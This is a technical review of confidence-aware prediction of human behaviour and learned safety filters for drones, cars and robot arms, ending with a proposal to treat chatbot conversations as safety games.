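### How the planner estimates the risk of a collision

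The planner looks for a route on which the estimated probability of a collision stays below 1%. At each moment along a candidate route, it adds up the predicted probability that the person is inside a box around the quadcopter. The box includes the FaSTrack bound on how far the quadcopter can stray from its plan.

It is harder to combine these figures into a risk for the whole route. As with the coverage of an error range along a path, the total depends on how the risks at different moments are correlated. If the risk is 0.9% at each of ten moments, the total can be anywhere from 0.9%, if the same possible walk causes the risk at all ten, to 9%, if a different walk causes it at each. An exact answer requires the probability of every walk the person might take, and there are too many to check in flight.

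Fisac and colleagues use the highest risk at any single moment as their estimate for the route, here 0.9%. This is a lower bound on the combined risk, because a collision could also happen at other moments. Treating the moments as independent would be simple but far too pessimistic. If the computer checked 100 moments instead of ten on the same route, each with a risk of 0.9%, the estimate would rise from about 9% to 60%. Bajcsy calls the chosen figure a lower bound of an upper bound, because the box already assumes the worst tracking error at each moment.

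The quadcopter compensates for this optimism by replanning. If the person turns towards it, the estimated risk rises and the planner looks for another route. But replanning helps only while the quadcopter can still get out of the way. If a person 60 cm away turns straight towards the quadcopter, the protected square reaches it in about 0.45 seconds, in which time the quadcopter can move 11 cm.

Fisac and colleagues therefore promise too much when they describe their trajectories as collision-free "with arbitrarily high probability". Bajcsy is more careful, stating that the method provides no strong safety certificate and that having a safe plan now does not guarantee having one later.

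### Forty-eight recorded walks

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system. They replayed each walk in a simulation in which a quadcopter had to reach its own goal. One version of the quadcopter estimated β as it flew. A second kept β fixed at 10 (high confidence), and a third kept it fixed at 0.05 (low confidence).

| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
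|---|---|---|
| Known goal, clear floor | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Known goal, spill unknown to the robot | Largest with estimated β | Shortest with estimated β |
| Two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with estimated β |

The spill test is the best evidence for the method, because the quadcopter was safer and faster there. When the person headed for an unknown goal, all three versions were about equally safe, so the method only saved time. With the complete model, estimating β did no harm, but there was nothing for it to improve.

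Surprisingly, the low-confidence quadcopter came closer to the person in the spill setting than the one that estimated β did. This may be because a low β describes someone who picks each step almost at random, not a worst case, and such a person doesn't get far. After nine steps of a third of a metre in random directions, they are typically 1 m from the start, while someone walking straight ahead has covered 3 m.

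The 1% threshold adds to this effect. If the forecast spreads thinly over a large area, every box may contain less than 1% of the probability, and the planner may treat the whole area as free. Bajcsy found that the region above the threshold covers a shrinking share of the places the person could reach as the forecast extends further ahead. The forecast would cover all of them only if the threshold were zero, and the robot would then freeze again.

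### A driver who does not stop

Drivers respond to lanes, signs and each other, so distance to a goal is too crude a score for traffic. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) add a confidence estimate, β, to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts a driver's steering and acceleration as a normal distribution. They divide the variance by β. At β = 1 the prediction is unchanged, and at 0.03, the lowest value they allow, the distribution is almost six times as wide.

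The computer then cuts this distribution down to a range around its mean and finds every position the other car could reach within three seconds using commands in that range. Recomputing these positions whenever β changes would take too long, so a neural network learns the solutions for many ranges in advance, as with the friction coefficient in the car filter described earlier. A lookup takes about 4 milliseconds.

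In one scene from recorded traffic data, a self-driving car approaches an intersection at 21 m/s with the right of way. Other cars are waiting at a stop sign, and one of them starts to move. Trajectron++ takes the neighbouring cars into account and predicts that this car will wait too. As the car keeps moving, confidence in the prediction drops at once, and the predicted region grows until it overlaps the self-driving car's path.

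This happens 47.8 m before the stop line, and the self-driving car stops in time by braking at 4.6 m/s². A caption in the same paper gives 37.3 m as the distance at which the car starts to brake, which would still leave enough room. Without the confidence estimate, the car detects the danger only 5.83 m before the line and crashes, because it needs 22 m to stop even at its braking limit of 10 m/s². In another scene, a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane. The warning comes at 52.46 m with the confidence estimate, but only at 10.49 m without it, which is again too late.

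Two seconds of extra warning is a large gain. But Nakamura and Bansal picked these scenes because they expected the network to predict them badly, and they tuned the lowest β by hand until the car was safe in both. The results don't show how often the same settings would make a car brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

The settings are also less cautious than "no confidence" suggests. The range keeps only the central 7.5% of the distribution, which at β = 0.03 corresponds to the central 41% of the network's original prediction, so the other driver could well act outside that range. The analysis partly compensates by letting the driver hold the most extreme command in the range for the full three seconds.

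### Drivers who respond to the robot

A model that ignores the robot car will fail to predict that a human driver might slow down to let it merge, because slowing down does not help the driver reach a goal. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, therefore model the encounter as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader chooses a trajectory and a follower adapts to it. Each driver has their own score, which rewards progress, comfort and avoiding collisions, so the other driver is no longer modeled as an adversary.

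The robot uses the driver's recent motion to estimate whether the driver is leading or following, and to estimate β, which now measures how well the game explains the driver's behaviour. It discards trajectories that are very unlikely under the current estimate. The strongest braking, acceleration and steering in the remaining trajectories set the opponent's range in an ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi game. If β is low, hardly any trajectory is unlikely enough to discard, and the range returns to everything the other car can physically do.

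The researchers simulated merging at a roundabout, with 20 runs for each type of driver. The table gives the percentage of time steps in which the safety filter overrode the robot's planner.

| Simulated driver | Worst-case filter | Confidence-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Plays it with some noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither filter allowed a collision, and lane changes on a highway gave the same pattern. The confidence-aware filter interfered much less than the worst-case filter when the other driver was cooperative, and became almost as cautious when the driver was distracted. Twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

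Tian and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. Without β, the filter always relied fully on the game model, and the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs. When they kept β but used a model in which drivers ignore the robot, there were no collisions. However, β stayed low even with a perfectly cooperative driver, and the filter intervened in 24.7% of time steps, about as often as the worst-case filter. Confidence estimates therefore protect against a bad model, but the filter still needs a good model to avoid unnecessary interventions.

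In 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, the confidence-aware unsafe sets were much smaller than the worst-case ones, and the drivers entered them less often. Tian and colleagues attribute the remaining entries to caution in their method, which still treats the other driver as an opponent within the reduced range.

How well a game model fits can also change within a single encounter. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) fitted rationality to recorded left turns at different distances from the point where the two cars' paths cross. One driver's rationality increased all the way to that point, while the other's peaked 12 m before it. A fixed β would be wrong for at least part of the turn, which is a good reason to keep updating it.

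### Faster predictions for more people

Early versions of these predictions were slow, so the robots had to move slowly and could deal with at most two people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, replaced the calculation over all possible positions with 8,192 random samples. For each sample, their method draws a goal and a β according to their current weights, then simulates the person's path step by step. The samples are independent, so a graphics processor can simulate them all at the same time.

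Forecasting ten steps for one person took 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Lu and colleagues report a 300-fold speed-up over plain Python code on an ordinary processor, but compiled code on that same processor took 0.229 seconds, so the graphics processor itself accounts for a factor of about 29. While the forecast is being computed, a person walking at 1.42 m/s covers 33 cm with the compiled code and about 1 cm with the graphics processor.

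They then had a wheeled robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 m room while people walked to randomly chosen places. With five people and 21 possible goals, the system made 11 forecasts a second, slightly more than the 10 the planner needed. With two people and a faster planner, it made 45 a second, and the robot reached 1.1 m/s.

The experiments also had near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to mismatch between the model and real people. At first the robot was too cautious among several people because the forecasts of where they might go filled most of the free floor. The researchers solved this by having the forecasts rule out fast movement for anyone standing still. This frees a lot of space, but the robot is no longer cautious around a person who is about to start walking.

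### What a low β cannot explain

The robot can infer from a low β that a person has not moved as the model predicted, but not why. Someone avoiding a spill will be back on course after a step or two. Someone walking to an unknown goal will probably continue in a straight line, while a child at play might do anything. The best response differs in each case, but all three produce the same low β.

To avoid a collision in the next second, the robot often doesn't need to know why the person moved unexpectedly, because a wider forecast covers both a detour and a change of mind. The reason matters more for longer forecasts. In the spill setting in Bajcsy's dissertation, the forecast after a surprise covered a larger area but was still weighted towards the known goal. This suits a person taking a detour, but not one walking steadily somewhere else, whom a different model could easily predict.

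A designer could give the robot a competing hypothesis, for instance that people keep their present speed and direction. This rule does about as well on standard prediction benchmarks as the best learned models, according to *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026). If the rule explains a person's recent steps better than any known goal does, the robot can predict a straight walk instead of random wandering. But every added hypothesis takes more computation, and the list will never be complete.

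A high β can also mislead. If the robot's list of goals includes a door but not the printer behind it, a person heading for the printer matches the prediction perfectly until they walk past the door. Confidence depends on past steps, so it cannot fall until the person takes a step that doesn't fit the prediction. A robot that relies on it still needs enough distance to stay safe during that step.

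### When the robot changes what people do

Fisac and colleagues assume that people do not react to the robot. They consider this realistic for small drones that are supposed to keep out of people's way, and point out that a person who avoids the drone only makes a collision less likely. The assumption was bound to hold in their simulation because the person's movements came from a recording.

Testing a planner on replayed recordings of pedestrians can make it look worse or better than it is. *HiCrowd* (2026) found that some learned planners collided more often with replayed pedestrians, who never step aside. But replayed pedestrians also never dodge in the same direction as the robot, which can make a planner look better. Lu and colleagues noticed that people in their room often adjusted to the robot, which made them harder to predict.

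Counting on people to cooperate is also risky. Stratton and colleagues had 80 people work in pairs to build block towers in a cramped workspace while a robot drove back and forth between the tables. The robot used five prediction methods in turn. People often did not return the robot's cooperation, which supports the decision to assume none in advance, at least in tight spaces. The two methods chosen for their more elaborate models of human motion did not improve on simpler ones, and a method's average prediction error was a poor guide to how well the robot navigated.

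Reactions also undermine guarantees based on recorded data, such as those from conformal prediction. Suppose a researcher records 99 walks and measures the largest gap between the predicted and actual path in each. A radius equal to the 90th-smallest gap, drawn around the predicted path, will contain the next walk with at least 90% probability if that walk comes from the same conditions. But a car that uses this radius may drive closer to pedestrians than before, and they may then walk differently. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates rose by up to 9.6% when the radius was repeatedly recalibrated as the other agents responded.

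In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) try to keep the guarantee valid through every change of plan. The car starts with a radius known to be large enough, collects data, and calculates a new radius. Before using a new plan, it adds to that radius the greatest shift in the pedestrian's path that the change of plan could cause. As an example with invented figures, suppose the calculated radius is 0.8 m, the path can shift by at most 0.5 m for each m/s² of change in the car's acceleration, and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s². The radius for the new plan is then 1.0 m.

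The guarantee depends on that limit of 0.5 m, another Lipschitz constant that someone has to know beforehand. Such a constant is harder to justify for people than for air. A pedestrian at the kerb either crosses or waits, and a slightly slower car can change that decision, and so change where the pedestrian ends up by several metres. A constant large enough to cover that would make the radius so large that the car could change its plan only in tiny steps.

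## What changes when the model of the dynamics is learned from data?

Nobody has usable equations for how a Jenga tower moves when a robot arm pulls out a block. Whether the tower stands depends on the friction and weight at dozens of contacts, which the robot's cameras can't measure. For tasks like this, engineers replace the equations of motion with a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings to predict the result of an action.

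World models often predict in a compressed form. An *encoder* turns the camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A classifier trained on recordings with the failures marked replaces the margin l(x). The one-step rule of the safety game still works with z in place of x, so a program can build a *latent safety filter* by computing the safety value entirely from the model's predictions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built such a world model for a Jenga-playing arm, with 1,536 numbers in each latent state.

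Disturbances are much harder to define when the model's state is a learned latent vector. An engineer can interpret a range of ±1.5 m/s² but not a range of ±0.3 in the 700th latent number.

### Wrong predictions, wrong values and missing information

If the Jenga filter allows a pull and the tower falls, the world model may have predicted that the tower would stand. Such an error is ordinary model mismatch, which a disturbance range could in principle cover.

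Alternatively, the predictions were right, but the network that approximates V gave a positive value to a state from which safety could no longer be guaranteed. Widening the disturbance range doesn't correct this, because the error arises in solving the game. The error can be large, as it was in the simulated city flights that used learned values.

The latent state may also lack the information that determines the outcome. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies a robot that melts wax in a pan, where the danger is overheating and a colour camera does not measure heat. During training, the model had to reconstruct infrared images, although it received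 only colour images as input. This encouraged the encoder to keep any visible signs of heat. Such training cannot help if a hot pan and a cool pan look exactly alike to the colour camera.

### Learning the game by playing it

The robot dog of Oh and colleagues is described by 36 variables, far too many to compute with on a grid. They instead use *adversarial reinforcement learning*, in which two networks play the safety game against each other in a simulator. One outputs the commands for the robot's 12 joints. The other takes the state and the command as input and determines where and in which direction to push the torso, with up to 50 newtons. A third network, the *critic*, estimates the safety value of each combination of state, command and push.

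After each simulated step, the critic moves its estimate towards the value given by the one-step rule. The controller changes its commands to raise the critic's estimate, and the adversary changes its pushes to lower it. The adversary learns faster, so that it stays close to its best reply while the controller improves.

Learning programs usually add a discount factor γ to the rule, which for a game without an opponent becomes

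V(z) = (1 − γ)·l(z) + γ·min { l(z), max over u of V(z′) }.

This is the value of a game that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. The chance of ending makes repeated updates converge to one answer. Seo and colleagues raised γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training for their robot arm, which lengthened the average game from about 7 steps to 10,000. This let the networks learn to avoid immediate failures before distant ones.

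The exact game covers every push within the limit, but the learned version has a weaker guarantee. Under suitable conditions, training converges to a *local* equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change of strategy. Oh and colleagues prove that if the adversary is locally optimal, a command that meets the safety condition against it also meets the condition against all similar adversaries. A very different adversary could still topple the robot. To reduce this risk, they trained another adversary against controllers saved from several training runs, because a filter may issue commands that the final controller never would.

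That adversary also supplied the pushes in the 50 trials, all of which the robot survived. This is a harder test than random pushes, but 50 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%. Nobody knows how much worse the worst possible 50-newton push is than the worst one the adversary found.

### What random sampling can certify

A designer can check a learned safety value after training without knowing how the network computed it. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, do this for a simulated wheeled robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. The robot must always be able to reach a refuge within 8 seconds without a collision. Their network, trained on 250 exactly solved maps, takes a map of the obstacles and returns the whole safety value.

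To check the learned safe set, the designer draws random states from it and simulates the learned recovery policy from each. If 5% of the states in the set were unsafe, the chance of drawing 270 without hitting an unsafe one would be 0.95²⁷⁰, or about one in a million. After 270 successes, the designer can therefore be very confident that fewer than 5% are unsafe. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many variables the state has, which makes the check attractive for large systems.

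Muenprasitivej and Aksaray allow for some failed simulations and use 7,652 samples to test 30 candidate sets of different sizes on each new map. They divide the permitted one-in-a-million chance of a wrong certificate among the 30 tests, then keep the largest set that passes. Predicting and checking the sets took a third of a second on a coarse grid, compared with one second for the exact solution. The certified sets contained about 78% of the true set's volume and, in these tests, no states outside it.

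The simulations contain no disturbances, so the method calculates how far disturbances could push the robot off its simulated path and requires the path to clear every obstacle by more than that distance. With drift of up to 2 cm/s in each direction and a turning error of up to 0.01 radians per second, this distance grows to 55 cm after 8 seconds. In 4,000 further simulations with random disturbances within these limits, the robot never collided but twice failed to reach the refuge in time.

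The certificate covers errors in the learned value, but it still assumes that the equations of motion and the disturbance range are correct. A sloping floor that adds 10 cm/s of drift would carry the robot 80 cm off course in 8 seconds, and the certificate would no longer hold. The 5% refers to states drawn evenly from the set, but a robot visits some states more often than others. If the bad states lie together along a route the planner often selects, the robot may meet them far more than 5% of the time.

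### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A learned model can predict physically impossible motion in situations missing from its training data, an error that equations rarely make. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on images of a simulated car but left out recordings of the car entering a rectangular obstacle. When they used the model to predict a drive into the rectangle, the predicted car vanished from the danger zone and reappeared in a safe place. A safety value computed from such predictions wrongly classifies the rectangle as safe.

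The predicted state looks ordinary, so checking only the state misses the jump. Seo and colleagues check the step that leads to that state. They train five or ten small networks, each from different random starting weights, to predict a normal distribution over the next latent state. The networks' predictions should agree where there was plenty of training data, but little constrains them to agree elsewhere.

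The measure of disagreement has to separate ignorance from chance. If every network predicts the same wide spread of outcomes, the step is random but familiar. They therefore take the entropy (a measure of spread) of the averaged prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual ones. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, their formula reduces to

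w = −ln[(1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²))/2].

If the means are equal, w is zero however large σ is. If they are two standard deviations apart, w is 0.38. The value of w never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

The threshold for w comes from recordings kept out of training, 30 of them for Jenga. For each recording, the program finds the level that w stays below in 90% of the steps. It takes the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the threshold ε. By conformal prediction, there is at least a 90% chance that w will stay below ε in 90% of the steps of a new recording made under the same conditions.

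The new failure condition combines the old margin with the threshold:

margin = min { l(z), κ·(ε − w) },

where κ is a positive scaling constant. A step with w above ε now counts as a failure, just like a fallen tower. Solving the game with this margin gives a filter that acts before the robot reaches a state from which it could no longer avoid unfamiliar territory. The quadrotor's Bayesian monitor, by comparison, reacted to doubt only when it arose.

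In one test, the simulated car's training data contained 1,000 careful drives around an obstacle and 50 random ones. The ordinary latent filter classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for the new one. From 181 difficult starting points, the car stayed safe in 82% of runs with the new filter and 63% with the ordinary one. The two filters were equally accurate when the data included 500 random drives, so the method matters most when data are scarce.

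For Jenga, the researchers recorded 720 attempts, including 90 failures. They then replayed the commands from 50 attempts that had brought the tower down, this time with a filter allowed to intervene. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary latent filter, but in only 8% with the new one. The tests used a real machine, although the blocks were always arranged in the same way.

A simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three gained less. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with the new one, which also left 8% of runs unfinished. When the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the failure rates rose to 52%, 49% and 22%.

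If even the safe policy's action leads to too much disagreement, the robot stops and asks for help. This works for an arm beside a table, but a falling quadrotor cannot stop and wait.

### An adversary inside the learned model

Avoiding unfamiliar steps does not protect against bad luck in familiar ones. The filter just described averages over the outcomes possible under the world model. An arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula may succeed on average and still flip the egg whenever there is little oil. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) reintroduces an adversary, which its method, LUCID, lets alter the model's prediction at every step.

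Limits on the adversary replace the assumed disturbance set. The altered prediction must stay close to the original in *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, moving the mean by Δ produces a divergence of Δ²/(2σ²). If the limit is 2, for example, the adversary can move the mean by up to two standard deviations. This distance is large where the model's uncertainty is high and small where it is low, so the disturbance range varies with the state and the command, and nobody has to specify it in physical units.

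Seo and Bajcsy set the budget by comparing predicted latent states with the encodings of the images that actually followed. They take the largest divergence in each held-out recording and choose a budget that covers nearly all the recordings, 99% in the car tests. A second limit requires the altered state to resemble states from the training data. Without it, the adversary could pick latent states that represent physically impossible events, such as one block falling through another.

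The car test used two hidden disturbances. One randomly changed the sign of the steering command. The other pushed the car sideways or along its path at up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs that ended with the car hitting the obstacle.

| Latent filter | Steering flips | Position pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted outcome | 11.4 | 21.8 |
| Worst of ten sampled outcomes | 6.1 | 3.4 |
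| LUCID | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Sampling ten outcomes looks nearly as good against pushes, but it rejected 16% of the safe states, compared with 2% for LUCID. LUCID's results depended heavily on the limits on the adversary. Doubling the divergence budget made LUCID reject 73% of the safe states under pushes, and halving it made LUCID accept 27% of the unsafe ones. Removing the resemblance limit made it reject 76% of the safe states.

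Next, a simulated arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third, while the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness changed from run to run. Without a filter, 54% of runs failed, and the filter based on average outcomes did no better. LUCID cut failures to 19% and raised successes from 44% to 73%. With a different task controller, it reduced failures by less, from 42% to 24%. When the adversary had no resemblance limit, the filter was so cautious that the arm never completed the task.

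Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physical settings each. With LUCID, 77 demonstrations stayed free of failures in all 20 settings, compared with 10 without a filter. But the share of runs that completed the task hardly changed, at 34% with LUCID and 33% without a filter, so in this test LUCID mostly turned failures into unfinished attempts.

On the real arm, two kinds of tape on the spatula's surface imitated more or less oil, and LUCID lowered the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In another experiment, a large pretrained robot controller proposed eight courses of action at a time, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted outcome. Judging the proposals by LUCID's pessimistic predictions raised the success rate from 35% to 70%. With 20 trials per method, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 18.

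### When the error estimate comes from the same data

Both methods estimate the model's error from the same data used to learn the model, so the model and the error estimate can both be wrong at once, as with the quadrotor's Gaussian process.

The five Jenga networks also share one encoder. If the encoder discards the difference between a dry block and a sticky one, all five can make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction for a familiar step can still be inaccurate.

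A more basic problem is that the calibration uses only recordings from familiar conditions, because nobody can supply a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. Its guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not how many dangerous unfamiliar conditions score below the threshold. Even the limit on false alarms is loose with 30 recordings, because the nominal 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. A given set of 30 has about a 4% chance of producing true coverage below 80%.

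LUCID's adversary can choose only among outcomes that the world model has learned to represent, as Seo and Bajcsy concede, so it has fewer options than a physical opponent. If no egg in the 900 training recordings ever stuck to the spatula, the adversary can't make one stick, and the resemblance limit would probably rule out that outcome anyway. The good results in the car test don't address this problem, because the training drives contained the same kinds of disturbance as the test drives. The adversary also steers predictions away from typical recordings, which weakens a coverage guarantee that holds only for such recordings.

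The disagreement filter counts an unfamiliar step as a failure, while LUCID prevents its adversary from choosing one. A robot could sensibly use LUCID to handle variation found in the data and the disagreement threshold to detect steps the data don't cover.

These filters can still be useful despite the objection. In one car test, the training data contained no failures, yet the disagreement filter correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. It succeeded because the forbidden region was also the region without data. Errors in regions with plenty of data are the dangerous ones, and correcting them takes information from another source, such as an infrared camera or prediction errors measured in operation, which *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses to make a latent filter more cautious.

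### A conversation as a safety game

Latent states can also describe systems without physical dynamics, such as conversations. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac propose treating the interaction between a person and an AI system as a safety game. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Advice to put the kernels in a bowl does no immediate harm, but a few messages later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe reply would specify a microwave-safe bowl from the start, just as a car brakes before it reaches stopped traffic.

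The state is the AI system's internal representation of the conversation. The control is the system's next message or another action, such as an online purchase. The disturbance is any action by the person within the *predictive action bound*, which is the set of actions the system treats as possible given its current state. The failure set contains the states in which, by the system's estimate, the person may have been seriously harmed. The one-step rule has the same form as before, and the opponent is an imaginary worst-case user.

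The corresponding filter replaces a proposed message if a monitor predicts that sending it would leave a fallback policy unable to prevent harm. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the system never enters its failure set if the conversation starts in a state the monitor correctly classifies as safe and the person's actions stay within the bound. The paper is a research plan and reports no test of such a filter.

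The action bound is the weak point. A quadrotor's disturbance is an acceleration, with a unit and a size. Physics limits it, and the vehicle can measure it many times a second. Human replies have no comparable scale, so a designer can't set a numeric limit such as 1.5. If the bound allows every possible action, the child may use a metal bowl whatever the chatbot writes, and there may be no safe message, much as the quadrotor had no safe position in a small room with a walking person.

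Bajcsy and Fisac suggest excluding reckless behaviour, such as a harmful act by someone who knows the consequences, but this requires the system to infer what the person knows. They also suggest using a language model to generate many possible replies to help construct the bound. But a sample of plausible replies is likely to miss the rare one that matters, as ten sampled outcomes sometimes did for the simulated car. The bound also depends on how the system represents the user, so if it mistakes a child for an adult, it will exclude the actions it should plan for.

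The theorem's guarantee also covers only failures that the system can recognise. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may not detect that a remark has hurt someone. This also makes it hard to correct the action bound. A quadrotor that meets a stronger downdraught than its designer assumed can measure the excess within a fraction of a second. The chatbot may never receive evidence that its bound was wrong, because the child might start the microwave after the conversation has ended.
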